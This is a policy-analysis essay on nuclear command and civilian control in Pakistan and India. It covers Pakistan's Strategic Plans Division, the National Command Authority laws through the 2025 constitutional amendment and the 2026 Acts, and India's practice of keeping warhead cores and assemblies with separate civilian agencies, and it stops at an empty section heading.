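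Sharif came closest to reversing the pattern. He won a large majority in 1997 and took away the president's power to dismiss governments. In May 1998, after India's nuclear tests, he chaired several meetings of the cabinet's defence committee before Pakistan tested its own weapons. These meetings are the best evidence that an elected prime minister has made a major nuclear decision since 1977. In October 1998 he got the army chief, General Jehangir Karamat, to resign and appointed Musharraf in his place. For a year Sharif had formal authority over the weapons and had shown that he could replace the head of the army, which held them. Musharraf overthrew him in October 1999.

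### The Strategic Plans Division and the law

Musharraf created the SPD soon after he became army chief, by separating nuclear work from the Combat Development Directorate's other business. He moved it to the three services' joint headquarters and added the nuclear operations of the navy and air force. Lieutenant General Khalid Kidwai took charge in December 1998, and by March 1999 the division was functioning as the secretariat of a National Command Authority that had not yet been established.

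Musharraf presented the plan for that Authority to Sharif and his ministers in April 1999. Sharif approved it in principle but asked his foreign minister to examine it because he feared it would give the army too large a role in national security. *National Command Authority*, a Federation of American Scientists page last updated in March 2000, repeats an unsourced claim that civilian reluctance to confide in the military about nuclear control was among the causes of the coup. Feroz Khan gives more weight to that summer's fighting with India at Kargil, in Kashmir. The military government approved the Authority on 2 February 2000.

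Musharraf chaired the Authority for the next seven years, even as his office changed. In 2000, as chief executive, he announced that the head of government would chair it. After the elections of October 2002 produced a prime minister, Musharraf, by then president, announced that the president would chair it instead.

Musharraf put this arrangement into law by ordinance in December 2007, after deciding to leave the army but stay on as a civilian president. The country was under emergency rule and he had dissolved parliament. The Business Recorder printed the text in *National Command Authority established* (2007). As chairman, the president held all the Authority's powers, appointed the SPD's director general, and could delegate any of his powers to the director general or to anyone else he thought suitable. Courts could question decisions taken under the ordinance only where it allowed them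 to. The ordinance gave the presidency more legal power over the arsenal than any civilian office had held before, but Musharraf had designed the post for himself.

Musharraf resigned eight months later, and the powers passed to Asif Ali Zardari, Benazir Bhutto's widower. In November 2009 Zardari gave up the chair to the prime minister, Yousuf Raza Gilani. The timing was partly due to the Supreme Court, which had given parliament until 28 November to deal with Musharraf's ordinances. Parliament had not passed the bills, so Zardari reissued 28 of the ordinances and amended this one. His spokesman called the transfer a "giant leap forward" for the elected parliament and prime minister, Dunya News reported in *President Zardari re-promulgates 28 Ordinances*.

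Parliament made the change permanent in the National Command Authority Act, 2010. The National Assembly of Pakistan lists the Act under 28 January, while Feroz Khan dates its passage through parliament to March. It gave the prime minister less power as chairman than Musharraf had given himself in the 2007 ordinance. Under the bill's clause on the chairman's powers, quoted by Rediff (2010), the powers now belonged to the Authority as a whole, and the chairman exercised them on its behalf. He could delegate them in consultation with the Authority, and the clause named only two officers as recipients, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee and the SPD's director general. Those officers could then delegate the powers to any employee of the Authority.

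Feroz Khan explains in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2019) that Zardari continued to make the national decisions until 2013, while two successive prime ministers chaired the Authority. After Sharif returned that year, the prime minister both chaired the Authority and led the government in fact. His party's manifesto had promised to reform the nuclear command, but the party did not do so during its five years in office.

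Elected politicians did change the 2010 Act in 2016, but in the SPD's favour, removing an outside check on the organisation that holds the weapons. That February the Supreme Court had ruled that employees of the nuclear and missile organisations could take job disputes to court, as Malik (2016) reported in *Workers’ rights*. In December parliament passed the *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2016*, published in the Gazette of Pakistan, which removed the legal basis for the ruling. It declared the staff rules non-statutory with effect from 2010, whatever any court had said. It also required the government to fund the Authority through the SPD. The Islamabad High Court later held that these employees could not bring such cases before constitutional courts, because the country's nuclear assets had to be protected, according to Dawn's *IHC dismisses petitions filed by employees of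 strategic organisations*.

### The system before November 2025

Pakistan's nuclear command had three levels until November 2025, when the 27th Amendment to the constitution changed it. The National Command Authority and its two committees were at the top, the Strategic Plans Division (SPD) was in the middle, and the strategic commands of the army, navy and air force were at the bottom.

| Body | Led by | Others who sat or served in it | Work |
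|---|---|---|---|
| National Command Authority | Prime minister | Ministers for foreign affairs, defence, finance and the interior; chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee; army, navy and air force chiefs; SPD's director general as secretary | Formal control of all nuclear and space programmes |
| Employment Control Committee | Prime minister, with the foreign minister as deputy | Senior ministers and service chiefs | Nuclear policy, deployment and use |
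| Development Control Committee | Prime minister, with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs as deputy | Service chiefs and heads of the scientific organisations | Development of weapons and delivery systems |
| Strategic Plans Division | A lieutenant general from the army | More than 100 officers from the three services, and a security force | Planning, storage, budgets, movement of weapons, transmission of orders |
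| Strategic forces commands | The army, navy and air force separately | The units that operate missiles and aircraft | Training, maintenance and administration |

On paper the Authority had five civilians and four senior officers. If the SPD's director general counts as a member, as he did under the 2007 ordinance, there were five of each. The civilian majority had been larger before Zardari withdrew, because the president and the prime minister both had seats.

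Formal membership is also a poor guide to who attended. Lavoy reported in 2007 that the head of state and the service chiefs did not usually run the Development Control Committee, which was supposed to oversee the growth of the arsenal. Instead, the director general of the SPD, the committee's secretariat, chaired it, and the services sent their directors of operations.

Feroz Khan calls the SPD "incomparable to any other nuclear-armed state", meaning that no other country gives one organisation so many nuclear tasks. It prepares war plans and budgets, directs weapons development and storage, and controls the movement of nuclear forces. It also handles arms control and civilian nuclear technology in energy, farming and medicine. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, in *Strategic Plans Division (SPD)*, lists the atomic energy commission, A. Q. Khan's former laboratory and the space agency among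 the bodies the SPD administers, so the nuclear scientists, whom Zulfikar Ali Bhutto had placed directly under the prime minister, now answer to a military headquarters.

The SPD also has its own guards. Lavoy put its security division at about 8,000 military personnel in 2007, under a two-star general, with a separate directorate for counter-intelligence. Pakistan's main spy agency, the Inter-Services Intelligence Directorate, formed an outer ring of protection. The trade magazine Military Technology (2018) put the force at 21,000 to 25,000. The division may have roughly tripled, though the two figures may not count the same people.

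In peacetime these guards protect the warheads in storage, while the services train with missiles and aircraft at their own bases. Custody is military but centralised. Missile commanders in the field have no warheads, and only the SPD moves warheads out of storage. The arrangement is a serious barrier to a rogue officer in a distant garrison, but not to the SPD itself or to an army chief whose orders the SPD would follow.

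Locks and codes might give someone outside the army a share of control, but the public knows little about them. Feroz Khan, a former SPD director, believes that technicians probably build codes into the warheads when they assemble them, and that the SPD releases the codes once the Authority has ordered use. He writes of a "two or three-person rule" for carrying out the order, but does not say which number applies or whether any of these people is a civilian. If all of them belong to the SPD, the rule gives the prime minister no control over the weapons.

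Central control would also weaken in a war. In 2011 Pakistan introduced the Nasr, a missile with a range of 60 to 70 kilometres, to stop an Indian invasion on the battlefield. Feroz Khan writes that in a crisis the Authority could leave such weapons in storage, send the warheads out in separate parts, or send out complete weapons and give commanders standing instructions for use if they lost contact with headquarters. He considers the separated option highly unlikely and thinks the system would probably move towards the standing instructions, which he calls partial pre-delegation. Pakistani officials insist that the Authority would keep central control at every stage.

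### What prime ministers and presidents knew

The fighting at Kargil in the summer of 1999 produced the best-known story of a Pakistani leader who did not know what his army was doing with its nuclear weapons. Lavoy notes that American intelligence reportedly believed Pakistan had readied nuclear weapons to threaten India. Bruce Riedel, who worked on South Asia for President Bill Clinton, recalled in a 2002 paper that when Clinton raised the missile preparations at talks in Washington, Sharif seemed unaware of them. Pakistani officials have denied that Pakistan made any such preparations.

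Riedel, who was close to the talks, makes two separate claims. The first, that the army prepared missiles, rests on intelligence that the United States has not published. The second, about what Sharif knew, rests only on Riedel's reading of his reaction, and Sharif had good reason to look surprised in front of a president whose help he needed. If the Pakistani denials are true, Sharif's ignorance proves nothing, because there were no preparations for him to know about. The episode also came before the Authority existed, so at most it shows how badly informed a prime minister could be under the older, informal arrangement.

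In 2008 an interviewer asked Zardari, the Authority's civilian chairman, whether Pakistan would promise not to use nuclear weapons first. He replied that he was against nuclear warfare altogether, adding "Most definitely", and listeners took this as a yes. Zardari then held every power of the Authority under the 2007 ordinance, yet Kristensen and colleagues recount that the military pushed back, and the policy did not change. In May 2024 Kidwai, who had retired from the SPD and become an adviser to the Authority, stated flatly that Pakistan had no policy against using nuclear weapons first. Zardari may have spoken loosely and never tried to turn his answer into an order. Still, officers publicly corrected the chairman on a central point of nuclear policy, when one would expect the chairman to correct the officers.

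Imran Khan, who was chairman because he was prime minister, said in 2021 that he was "not sure whether we're growing" the arsenal. Heads of government often feign ignorance about secret weapons, but he could have declined to answer. Taken at face value, the remark means that he did not know whether the arsenal he formally controlled was growing.

Meetings of the Authority are hard to interpret because Pakistan also uses them as threats. In February 2019, after Indian aircraft bombed a site near the town of Balakot, the Authority met and a senior official told India, "I hope you know what the [National Command Authority] means". The armed forces' press office usually issues the public statements after meetings.

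The prime minister reportedly called a meeting of the Authority on 10 May 2025, after India had struck Pakistani military bases, but whether it took place is disputed. The defence minister told television viewers to treat the matter as "a very distant possibility" and not to discuss it, then denied that the meeting had happened. He had a seat on the Authority, so he was well placed to know whether it had met. The prime minister may have called a meeting and cancelled it, or it may have taken place and the minister may have denied it to calm people down. Perhaps the government only wanted India and the United States to hear that one was coming. None of these explanations shows who would have decided on nuclear use if the Authority had met to discuss it.

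### The case for and against

Feroz Khan defends the system by arguing that it kept the weapons safe from Pakistan's politics. Presidents dismissed elected governments in 1990, 1993 and 1996, and the army overthrew another in 1999. He finds no moment in these years when Pakistan was in danger of losing control of its arsenal. After 1999, officers built a professional organisation, brought the scientists under control and passed the system on intact when military rule ended in 2008, amid some of the worst violence in the country's history. He also sees broad agreement on the programme among politicians and soldiers, with each government continuing it from where the last left off.

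This argument for continuity has considerable merit. Prime ministers who rarely completed a term would have had trouble building a skilled nuclear staff, and the scientists' independence had already proved dangerous. Michael Krepon, an American analyst and a critic of the army's dominance, also counted a stable structure for nuclear decisions as an undeniable achievement of Musharraf's rule. But keeping the weapons in the same hands through every change of government not only protects them from political turmoil but also means that the voters' choice of government has little effect on them.

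Krepon wrote in 2009, just after Zardari gave up the chair of the Authority, that whichever civilian held it, "the decision making power rests in uniform". He expected members' votes to count unequally because the army remained the strongest voice on national security and the arbiter between rival politicians. Asadullah Ghalib, a political analyst in Lahore, thought the change mattered more. He told The National, in *Pakistan's president signs away nuclear control*, that the chair gave Gilani more credibility and made him a major player in dealings with the military. Part of his reasoning was that the army guarded the arsenal and would carry out any decision to use it.

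Feroz Khan's later work supports Krepon more than Ghalib. In most cases, he writes, the president or prime minister approves major policies that the SPD has prepared and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs has recommended. He finds it hard to conceive that Sharif had complete command of sensitive nuclear matters even after 2013. Part of the reason is that Sharif's cabinet committee on national security had the same members as the Authority but no staff like the SPD. A prime minister who wanted a second opinion on how many warheads Pakistan needed, or where to keep them, had no equally knowledgeable civilian office to consult.

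Defenders can fairly reply that presidents and prime ministers elsewhere also approve nuclear plans that officers have written. A leader who signs most of what the staff submits may agree with it, or the officers may have already taken the leader's objections into account. Civilian control is tested when the civilian refuses a proposal, and there is no public record of a Pakistani chairman refusing one from the SPD. Minutes of such a refusal, with proof that the officers obeyed, would be strong evidence of civilian control. So would proof that someone outside the armed forces must supply part of the code. Records of a prime minister asking for the location or number of the warheads and receiving no answer would be evidence against it.

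Appointments are public, unlike all of that. Kidwai still headed the SPD in early 2012, more than thirteen years after he took the post and about five after he retired from active duty. By then he had served under Sharif, Musharraf and the elected government that followed. The elected leaders may have kept him because they valued his experience, or because they did not think they could replace him. If a prime minister removed an SPD chief against the army chief's wishes and stayed in office, that would show that the chair carried real power over the people who hold the weapons.

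## Pakistan since November 2025: the new nuclear command and the dispute over it

In November 2025 Pakistan's parliament gave the army chief a second post, Chief of Defence Forces (CDF), and created a National Strategic Command for another army general to lead. Critics believe this put one man in charge of the country's nuclear weapons, while defenders believe parliament only brought the law up to date. The main legal texts are public and resolve part of this dispute, but none of them covers who stores the warheads.

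### The 27th Amendment

President Asif Ali Zardari approved the 27th Amendment to the constitution on 13 November 2025. Much of it sets up a new constitutional court, but one section rewrites part of Article 243, which covers command of the armed forces. Under the *Constitution (Twenty-seventh Amendment) Act, 2025*, as printed in the Gazette of Pakistan, the army chief is also the Chief of Defence Forces (CDF). The post of Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, formally the most senior in the armed forces, ceased to exist on 27 November. The president still appoints the heads of the three services on the prime minister's advice.

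Under a new clause, the prime minister appoints the Commander of the National Strategic Command on the army chief's recommendation. The commander must come from the army, although the navy and air force had strategic commands of their own.

Other clauses protect five-star officers. Field Marshal Asim Munir, the army chief, is the only one. He keeps his rank and uniform for life and shares the president's lifelong immunity from criminal proceedings. Parliament can remove him "from office" only by the procedure for impeaching a president, which takes two-thirds of the members of both houses. The text doesn't specify whether "office" means only his rank or also his post as army chief. Another clause refers to the end of a field marshal's command "under the law", so the rank and the post may be separate. Even so, a prime minister who wanted to dismiss Munir would probably first have to win the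 argument that they are.

The same week, Parliament passed the *Pakistan Army (Amendment) Act, 2025*, which restarted Munir's term from the day the government notified his appointment as CDF. The new term is five years, according to The News' *27th Constitutional Amendment gets presidential assent*. He was appointed on 4 December 2025, so he can stay until December 2030.

### The Commander of the National Strategic Command

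The Army Act amendments contain most of the published law on the commander, and nearly all of it concerns how long he can serve. The prime minister appoints a general for three years, on the army chief's recommendation, and sets the terms and conditions. Press reports describe one possible further term of three years, but the Gazette text allows the prime minister, again on the army chief's recommendation, to reappoint the commander for three years "and/or" extend his tenure by up to three, "from time to time". That could mean more than one extension. No court may hear a challenge to any of these decisions.

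The ordinary rules on a general's retirement age, length of service and removal do not apply to the commander while he holds the post. Parliament set no other procedure for removing him. The prime minister might be able to write one into the commander's terms and conditions, but the government has not published those terms.

The post stayed empty for almost eight months. On 24 July 2026 Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif promoted Lieutenant General Aamer Raza, the army's chief of the general staff, to full general and made him the first commander, The Express Tribune reported in *PM promotes Gen Aamer Raza to four-star rank* (2026). Raza took charge three days later in a ceremony at army headquarters and then called on Munir, according to the same newspaper's *General Syed Aamer Raza assumes office* (2026). At the end of July Zardari approved a high military honour for Raza, Dunya News reported.

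### The two Acts of August 2026

On 20 August 2026 the cabinet approved two more bills, and both houses passed them and they became law that day. One of them, the *Defense Forces of Pakistan Act, 2026*, gives the CDF "operational command and control" of the armed forces and makes him responsible to the federal government for it. The constitution had created his title without defining his powers over the navy and air force. Parliament backdated the Act to 13 November 2025, which covers the nine months in which he had held or awaited the post without those powers.

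The Act also makes the CDF the prime minister's principal military adviser and puts him in charge of a new Defence Forces Headquarters. He oversees matters with "strategic implications" for the armed forces. Pakistani officials often use "strategic" to mean nuclear, as in the name of the Strategic Plans Division (SPD), but the Act does not define the word.

The Act and the orders that the CDF issues under it override any inconsistent law, with no exception for the statute on the National Command Authority. If this provision is read literally, an order from Munir on a strategic matter could prevail over that statute. A court would have good reason to reject this reading, because parliament amended the statute on the same day and kept the prime minister as the Authority's chair.

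In its statement of reasons, attached to the National Assembly's text of the Act, the government does not mention nuclear weapons. It praises the cooperation between the three services during the fighting with India in May 2025 and concludes that they should have a joint headquarters under the CDF. This is an odd argument, since the services cooperated under the old structure, which had a Chairman and no CDF. The government may have wanted to make an informal wartime arrangement permanent.

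Members of parliament had little time to examine any of this. *NA passes Defence Forces Act 2026* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that the government added both bills through a supplementary agenda that day. An opposition member complained that her side had received no copies, and the law minister replied that the bills were on members' tablets. The opposition leader, Mahmood Khan Achakzai, asked for two or three days to read them. The opposition then boycotted the vote and walked out. In November 2025 the Assembly had passed the Army Act changes and three other bills in nine minutes without debate, according to Dunya News.

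The prime minister, the Authority's civilian chairman, formally supported the changes by chairing the cabinet meeting on 20 August and attending the Assembly's vote. His support is weak evidence about his power, because he may have thought the new structure was better or felt unable to oppose an army chief on whom his government depended.

### The Authority's membership before and after

The other law, the *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026*, is little more than a page long. It replaces the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs with the army chief and CDF throughout the 2010 Act. It also deletes one clause from the list of members and adds the Commander of the National Strategic Command to the end of the list.

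The clause letters in the amendment match the order in which the Stimson Center, an American research organisation, listed the members under Musharraf's 2007 ordinance. If the 2010 Act kept that order but made the prime minister the chair, the membership changed as follows.

| Place in the Act | Before 27 November 2025 | Under the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Prime minister | Prime minister |
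| Clause (a) | Foreign minister | Foreign minister |
| Clause (b) | Defence minister | Defence minister |
| Clause (c) | Finance minister | Finance minister |
| Clause (d) | Interior minister | Interior minister |
| Clause (e) | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Army chief and CDF |
| Clause (f) | Army chief | Navy chief |
| Clause (g) | Navy chief | Air force chief |
| Clause (h) | Air force chief | Commander of the National Strategic Command |
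| **Civilians** | 5 | 5 |
| **Officers** | 4 | 4 |
| **Army officers the law required** | 1 | 2 |
| **Army officers in practice** | 2 | 2 |

The civilians therefore keep their majority of one, which still disappears if the SPD's director general counts as a member.

The number of army officers did not change in practice because the last Chairman, Sahir Shamshad Mirza, was an army general, like most of his predecessors. But the law had allowed a Chairman from another service, and the air force's own law mentioned the post in a chapter heading until the *Pakistan Air Force (Amendment) Act 2025* removed the reference. The army now holds its second seat by law, and the holder needs the army chief's recommendation, which a Chairman did not need.

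Replacing the Chairman with the army chief throughout the 2010 Act may matter more than the change of seats. The 2010 bill let the prime minister delegate the Authority's powers to two officers, one of whom was the Chairman. If that clause passed into the Act unchanged, the army chief has taken the Chairman's place in it, and a prime minister could lawfully delegate those powers to him. It is unclear whether the delegated powers would include the right to order nuclear use, and there is no public evidence that any prime minister has made such a delegation.

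Parliament backdated this Act too, to the day the Chairman's post was abolished. For almost nine months, the law on Pakistan's nuclear command had named a post that no longer existed. The backdating corrected the text, but it does not show who did the Chairman's nuclear work during those months.

### Critics and defenders

The analysts Haleema Saadia and Ali Mustafa criticized the amendment in the magazine *Foreign Policy*. According to a hostile reply, The News' *Misreading the 27th* (2025), they described it as a dangerous turning point that would speed up authoritarian rule and threaten nuclear stability in South Asia. South Asian Voices, an online policy magazine, reports a fear among Pakistani analysts that giving a single office operational control of nuclear assets makes the command more vulnerable in a crisis and reduces civilians' role.

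Their concern applies to both halves of the always/never problem. If Munir misread an Indian attack, the commander sitting beside him might hesitate to contradict the man who had recommended him for the job. If an attack killed Munir, Pakistan would lose its army chief, the commander of all three services and the prime minister's principal military adviser, because he holds all of these roles.

Two Indian publications, The Wire and Millennium Post, in *One-Man Nuclear Command?*, argue that the old system provided some oversight by spreading control among soldiers and civilians. This overstates what the civilians lost, since they have as many seats as before, but it is more accurate about the officers. The Chairman was a four-star general outside the army chief's chain of command, and the SPD worked at his headquarters. Feroz Khan's 2020 report for the Institute for Security and Technology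 says that this headquarters and the SPD handled all nuclear matters on the prime minister's behalf. The prime minister therefore did not have to go through army headquarters to deal with the arsenal.

It is doubtful that the Chairman provided much of a check. He commanded no large forces of his own, and there is no well-known case of a Chairman blocking an army chief on a nuclear question. Combining the two roles is not new, since Musharraf was both Chairman and army chief in 1999. But critics find little reassurance in his example, because he took power in a coup that year.

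Defenders reply that the prime minister's authority is intact. Asia Times' *Pakistan’s nuclear command change much ado about nothing* correctly stresses that the federal government retains "control and command" of the armed forces under Article 243, a clause the amendment left alone. But the notes on earlier versions in *The Constitution of Pakistan* show that the article contained the same words before 2010. The words were therefore there during years when the army ran the nuclear programme, so their survival is weak evidence that civilians control it now.

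The article in Asia Times also describes the amendment as "organizational housekeeping", but the change was more than that. The article correctly predicted that parliament would replace the outdated references to the Chairman, but parliament could choose whom to put in his place. It gave all his functions under the 2010 Act to the army chief, the most powerful officer in the country. It could have given them to the new commander instead and left the army chief with his old seat.

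Some critics and defenders agree that the amendment recorded existing practice. JURIST's critical *Pakistan dispatch* (2025) argues that it formalised dominance the military already had. Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) puts more weight on the new powers, which it calls unprecedented. Both could be right about different parts of the text, because the army already ran the nuclear forces but no earlier army chief had a constitutional right to recommend who commands them.

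Writing a practice into the constitution also makes it harder to reverse. A future government with a simple majority could change an ordinary law on who nominates the nuclear commander, but it would need two-thirds of each house to change Article 243. The 27th Amendment also barred every court from questioning a constitutional amendment, so a legal challenge is unlikely to succeed.

Defenders have a stronger argument about missiles. In August 2025, three months after the fighting with India, Sharif announced an Army Rocket Force Command for conventional missiles. Defenders argue that with nuclear missiles under the National Strategic Command, Pakistan can keep the two kinds apart, and India is less likely to mistake a conventional strike for a nuclear one. This would be a real gain, since India would have only minutes to judge whether an incoming missile was nuclear. But Indian radar operators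 cannot see which headquarters ordered a launch, so they would need other signs, such as different bases and missiles. The two forces are also not fully separate, because the CDF has operational command of both.

### Custody, command and appointments

There is no public sign that custody of the weapons has changed. The 27th Amendment and the Acts that followed do not address warhead storage, and none of them abolishes the SPD. The SPD's officers and guards held the weapons before November 2025 and presumably still do.

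The separation between warheads and missiles may have changed. A launch used to need at least two military organisations, because the SPD kept the warheads and the services kept the missiles and aircraft. That division survives if the National Strategic Command has taken over only the services' nuclear units, but if it has also absorbed the SPD, one general controls both the warheads and the means of delivering them. EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, reports that the commander oversees the nuclear command and answers to the army's chain of command, which would fit either arrangement.

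The CDF, who is also the army chief, now has operational command of all three services, and the Defence Forces Act makes no exception for nuclear units. An air force squadron with a nuclear mission therefore comes under his command, whatever the National Strategic Command's exact role.

The National Command Authority, under the prime minister, still holds the authority to use nuclear weapons, which operational command does not include. But one officer now advises the prime minister, sits on the Authority and commands the forces that would carry out its decision. A prime minister who doubted his advice would have fewer senior officers to consult.

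The biggest change was to the power to appoint the commander. The prime minister signs the appointment, but apparently cannot choose someone the army chief has not recommended. The constitution says the prime minister "shall" appoint on this recommendation, while the Army Act says "may". Neither text covers what happens if he rejects the first name, so it is unclear whether he can ask for another, and so share the decision, or whether the army chief decides alone.

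The CDF can now also retire or discharge any member of the armed forces, or keep them in service past the usual age, except officers appointed under Article 243. The exception covers the navy and air force chiefs and Raza, whom the prime minister appoints under the same article. It does not appear to cover the SPD's director general, but a director general can keep the post after retiring from the military, as Kidwai's long tenure showed.

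### The rules nobody outside has seen

The public laws create the post of commander but do not set out which units belong to the command, whether the commander can order the SPD to release warheads, or whether the SPD's director general reports to the commander, to the CDF or directly to the Authority. The Defence Forces Act leaves detailed rules to the federal government and further orders to the CDF.

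Some of the answers may never be published. The 2016 amendment in the Gazette of Pakistan covers rules about the Authority's strategic organisations as well as its staff, and the Authority does not have to publish these rules. Pakistan has good reasons to keep launch procedures and storage sites secret, but it could publish a chart of who reports to whom without helping an enemy find its warheads.

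Such a chart would settle much of the argument about custody. If the SPD still answered to the Authority through its own director general and could refuse to release warheads to Raza without the Authority's order, the defenders' case would be much stronger. If the SPD took its orders from Raza or Munir, critics could fairly claim that the army chief had gained control of the warheads as well as the missiles. The text of any order delegating powers to Munir would show whether he could act without the prime minister.

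The dispute over appointments is more likely to be tested. Raza's first term ends in July 2029, a few months after Pakistan is due to elect a new parliament and more than a year before Munir's term ends. The new prime minister could extend Raza's tenure on Munir's recommendation or let it lapse. Appointing a successor Munir did not want would be much harder, because the law provides no source of candidates other than Munir.

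## India: weapons kept in parts by civilian agencies

India has reportedly kept its nuclear weapons disassembled for most of their existence, so a general would need the help of two civilian agencies to launch a nuclear attack without orders. India may now have made an exception for one submarine, because a crew on patrol has to carry complete weapons.

### How the parts come together

The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC) reportedly keeps the weapons' nuclear cores. BARC is the main laboratory of the Department of Atomic Energy, which answers directly to the prime minister. The Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), a civilian agency of the defence ministry, reportedly keeps the non-nuclear assemblies, including the high explosives that compress the core and the electronics that set them off. The military's Strategic Forces Command operates the missiles and would direct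 the aircraft and submarines in a nuclear war.

The evidence for this division is mainly the reports that Ramana and Borja cite. India has not published an account of who stores what, or of how the parts would meet, but the reported division implies a sequence:

1. The prime minister decides that the danger is great enough to assemble weapons.
2. The national security adviser passes the decision to BARC, DRDO and the Strategic Forces Command.
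3. Civilian teams bring a core and an assembly to the same place and put them together.
4. Military crews fit the finished warhead to a missile or aircraft.
5. Political leaders authorise its use, and the Strategic Forces Command fires it.

The African's *Unpacking India's Evolving Nuclear Strategy Amidst Regional Threats* (2026) describes authorisation codes at each stage of the Indian system. If that is right, political leaders can stop the process at several points before anyone has a usable weapon. The article calls the arrangement secure but poorly suited to a rapid response.

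The division gives civilians a physical veto until the third step is complete. If BARC refuses to release the cores, the armed forces can deliver only conventional explosives. After the fourth step, the military has a working weapon, and civilians lose the veto unless a lock or code replaces it.

Assembly is also dangerous because the cores have to travel, and an enemy who saw the convoys could take them for preparations to strike first. An enemy could also disarm India without hitting any missiles, by destroying the stores where the cores are kept. India can reduce that risk by using several stores, but then it needs more guards and more teams who can assemble a warhead.

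### Scientists and prime ministers before 1998

The split in custody between BARC and DRDO probably began with how they divided the work on the device that India tested in 1974. BARC made the plutonium core, and a DRDO laboratory worked on the explosive lenses around it. Each organisation later looked after the kind of part it knew how to make. Army engineers dug the shaft for the test, but Indira Gandhi, then prime minister, decided to hold it with a handful of advisers and scientists, and the armed forces received no weapon afterwards.

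Historians usually date the decision to build weapons that aircraft could deliver to 1989, under Indira Gandhi's son Rajiv. The government changed hands several times over the next nine years, but prime ministers from rival parties kept the same small circle of scientists and officials in charge. The arrangement therefore did not depend on one leader's dislike of generals.

The tests of May 1998 ended much of the secrecy. According to Ramana and Borja, the government then set up a National Security Council under the prime minister, with the ministers for defence, home affairs, external affairs and finance. An advisory Strategic Policy Group beneath it brought the service chiefs together with senior civil servants. The chiefs now had a regular place in discussions of national security, but they did not gain custody of any part of a warhead.

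An advisory board of outside experts wrote India's first draft nuclear doctrine, which the national security adviser released on 17 August 1999. The Arms Control Association's *India's Draft Nuclear Doctrine* notes that the caretaker government had not formally approved it. The draft allowed only the prime minister or a designated successor to release nuclear weapons. It also called for forces that could move quickly from peacetime arrangements to full readiness, which is difficult if three organisations each have to deliver a part.

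### Kampani's argument and the reply

Gaurav Kampani argues that secrecy left India with weapons it could not readily use. In an abstract published by the Rising Powers Initiative, he writes that India had no reliable and safe way to deliver a nuclear weapon until 1994 or 1995. Even then, political leaders kept the weapons out of military routines until the Kargil war with Pakistan in the summer of 1999. Much of his evidence comes from interviews that retired officials and officers gave years after the events.

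Indian leaders feared that the United States would press them to give up the programme if it learned how far the work had gone, so they told very few people. Kampani thinks this secrecy damaged the programme. The small group involved had to work on problems largely one after another, whereas an open project could have divided them among many teams working at the same time. Few people outside the group knew enough to check the scientists' progress.

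In *Threats, Institutions, and Nuclear Learning*, Kampani (2011) compares nuclear weapons to hardware and the organisations and procedures for using them to software. He argues that scholars of proliferation have paid too much attention to the hardware. A laboratory can build a bomb without consulting pilots, but before the air force can use it, someone has to work out how the bomb affects the aircraft, train the crew, write the orders and decide who may give them. India had a bomb well before it had done most of this work.

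Defenders of the old system reply that the delay suited a country that did not intend to strike first. *Is India Putting Nuclear Warheads to Sea?*, a 2026 explainer from India's World, cites Narang's summary of the official view that nuclear weapons are political tools for deterrence rather than for fighting wars. A country that can't fire at short notice reassures its neighbours that it isn't about to attack. On this view, India needs to be certain of retaliating but can take longer than an hour to do so.

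The reply justifies slow retaliation, but Kampani claims that before 1994 India could not have relied on retaliating at all. The no-first-use policy may be a good reason for keeping the weapons in parts, but it can't be the original one, because India announced it after the 1998 tests, when prime ministers had already been excluding the armed forces for decades.

A better defence is that deterrence depends on what an enemy believes. Kampani himself reports that by the early 1990s many academics, journalists and officials regarded India as a nuclear power in all but name. American policymakers thought India was holding back on principle, not because it lacked the means. India may therefore have got much of the benefit of an arsenal without having a usable one. The bluff would have failed as soon as a prime minister had to order retaliation, and it isn't clear that every prime minister knew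 it was a bluff.

Kampani's argument offers a reason other than fear of a coup for denying soldiers custody: secrecy, since telling the army would have meant telling thousands of people. But secrecy can't have been the only reason, because the cores reportedly stayed with BARC after the world learned of the weapons in 1998, and even after the armed forces got a nuclear command in 2003. Distrust of the military, habit or satisfaction with the arrangement may have kept them there.

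### India's Nuclear Command Authority

On 4 January 2003 the Cabinet Committee on Security, a group of senior ministers under the prime minister, disclosed parts of India's nuclear command structure. The statement from the Prime Minister's Office (2003) describes three bodies.

| Body | Head | Role in the 2003 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Political Council | Prime minister | Authorises the use of nuclear weapons, which no other body may do |
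| Executive Council | National security adviser | Supplies advice and information, and carries out the Political Council's directives |
| Strategic Forces Command | A military commander-in-chief | Manages and administers the strategic forces |

The ministers also said that India would use the weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on its territory or on its forces anywhere, and that the retaliation would be massive. They made one exception, keeping the option of a nuclear response to a major biological or chemical attack.

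India separates politicians from officers more clearly than Pakistan, where ministers and service chiefs sit on one Authority under the prime minister. In India, the Political Council decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and the service chiefs are understood to sit on the Executive Council with the heads of the scientific agencies. The chiefs can advise against an order but cannot vote on it, and they would have to help carry it out.

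The ministers did not mention BARC, DRDO or the storage of warheads. They appointed the new commander "to manage and administer all Strategic Forces". "Forces" could mean only the missiles and their crews, or the warheads as well. In their later doctrine, the armed forces assume that the warheads are included. If the government meant only the missiles and crews, its statement is consistent with the reports of cores in civilian custody.

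Joseph (2003), in *India sets up Strategic Forces Command*, wrote that the command would at first report to the chairman of the Chiefs of Staff Committee, on which the heads of the army, navy and air force sit. But its operational orders come from the national security adviser, an appointed official. Some Indian strategists find it odd that someone who is neither elected nor in uniform should instruct a nuclear commander, and they want the country's top military officer to have a place on the Political Council. However, the adviser can only pass on what the elected ministers have decided, and a general in the same position would also be unelected and would command troops.

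Very little is public about how the councils work. Rediff reported on a meeting of the nuclear command in September 2003, eight months after its creation. The national security adviser and the defence, external affairs and finance ministers attended. Officers called it a routine review, meant to get the chain of command working, and said the Executive Council had been meeting regularly. They also said the ministers heard about a recent Pakistani decision to redeploy nuclear forces. These are anonymous accounts of a single meeting, but they suggest that the ministers were receiving military information and that the officials on the Executive Council met more often than the ministers did.

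### Missiles in sealed canisters

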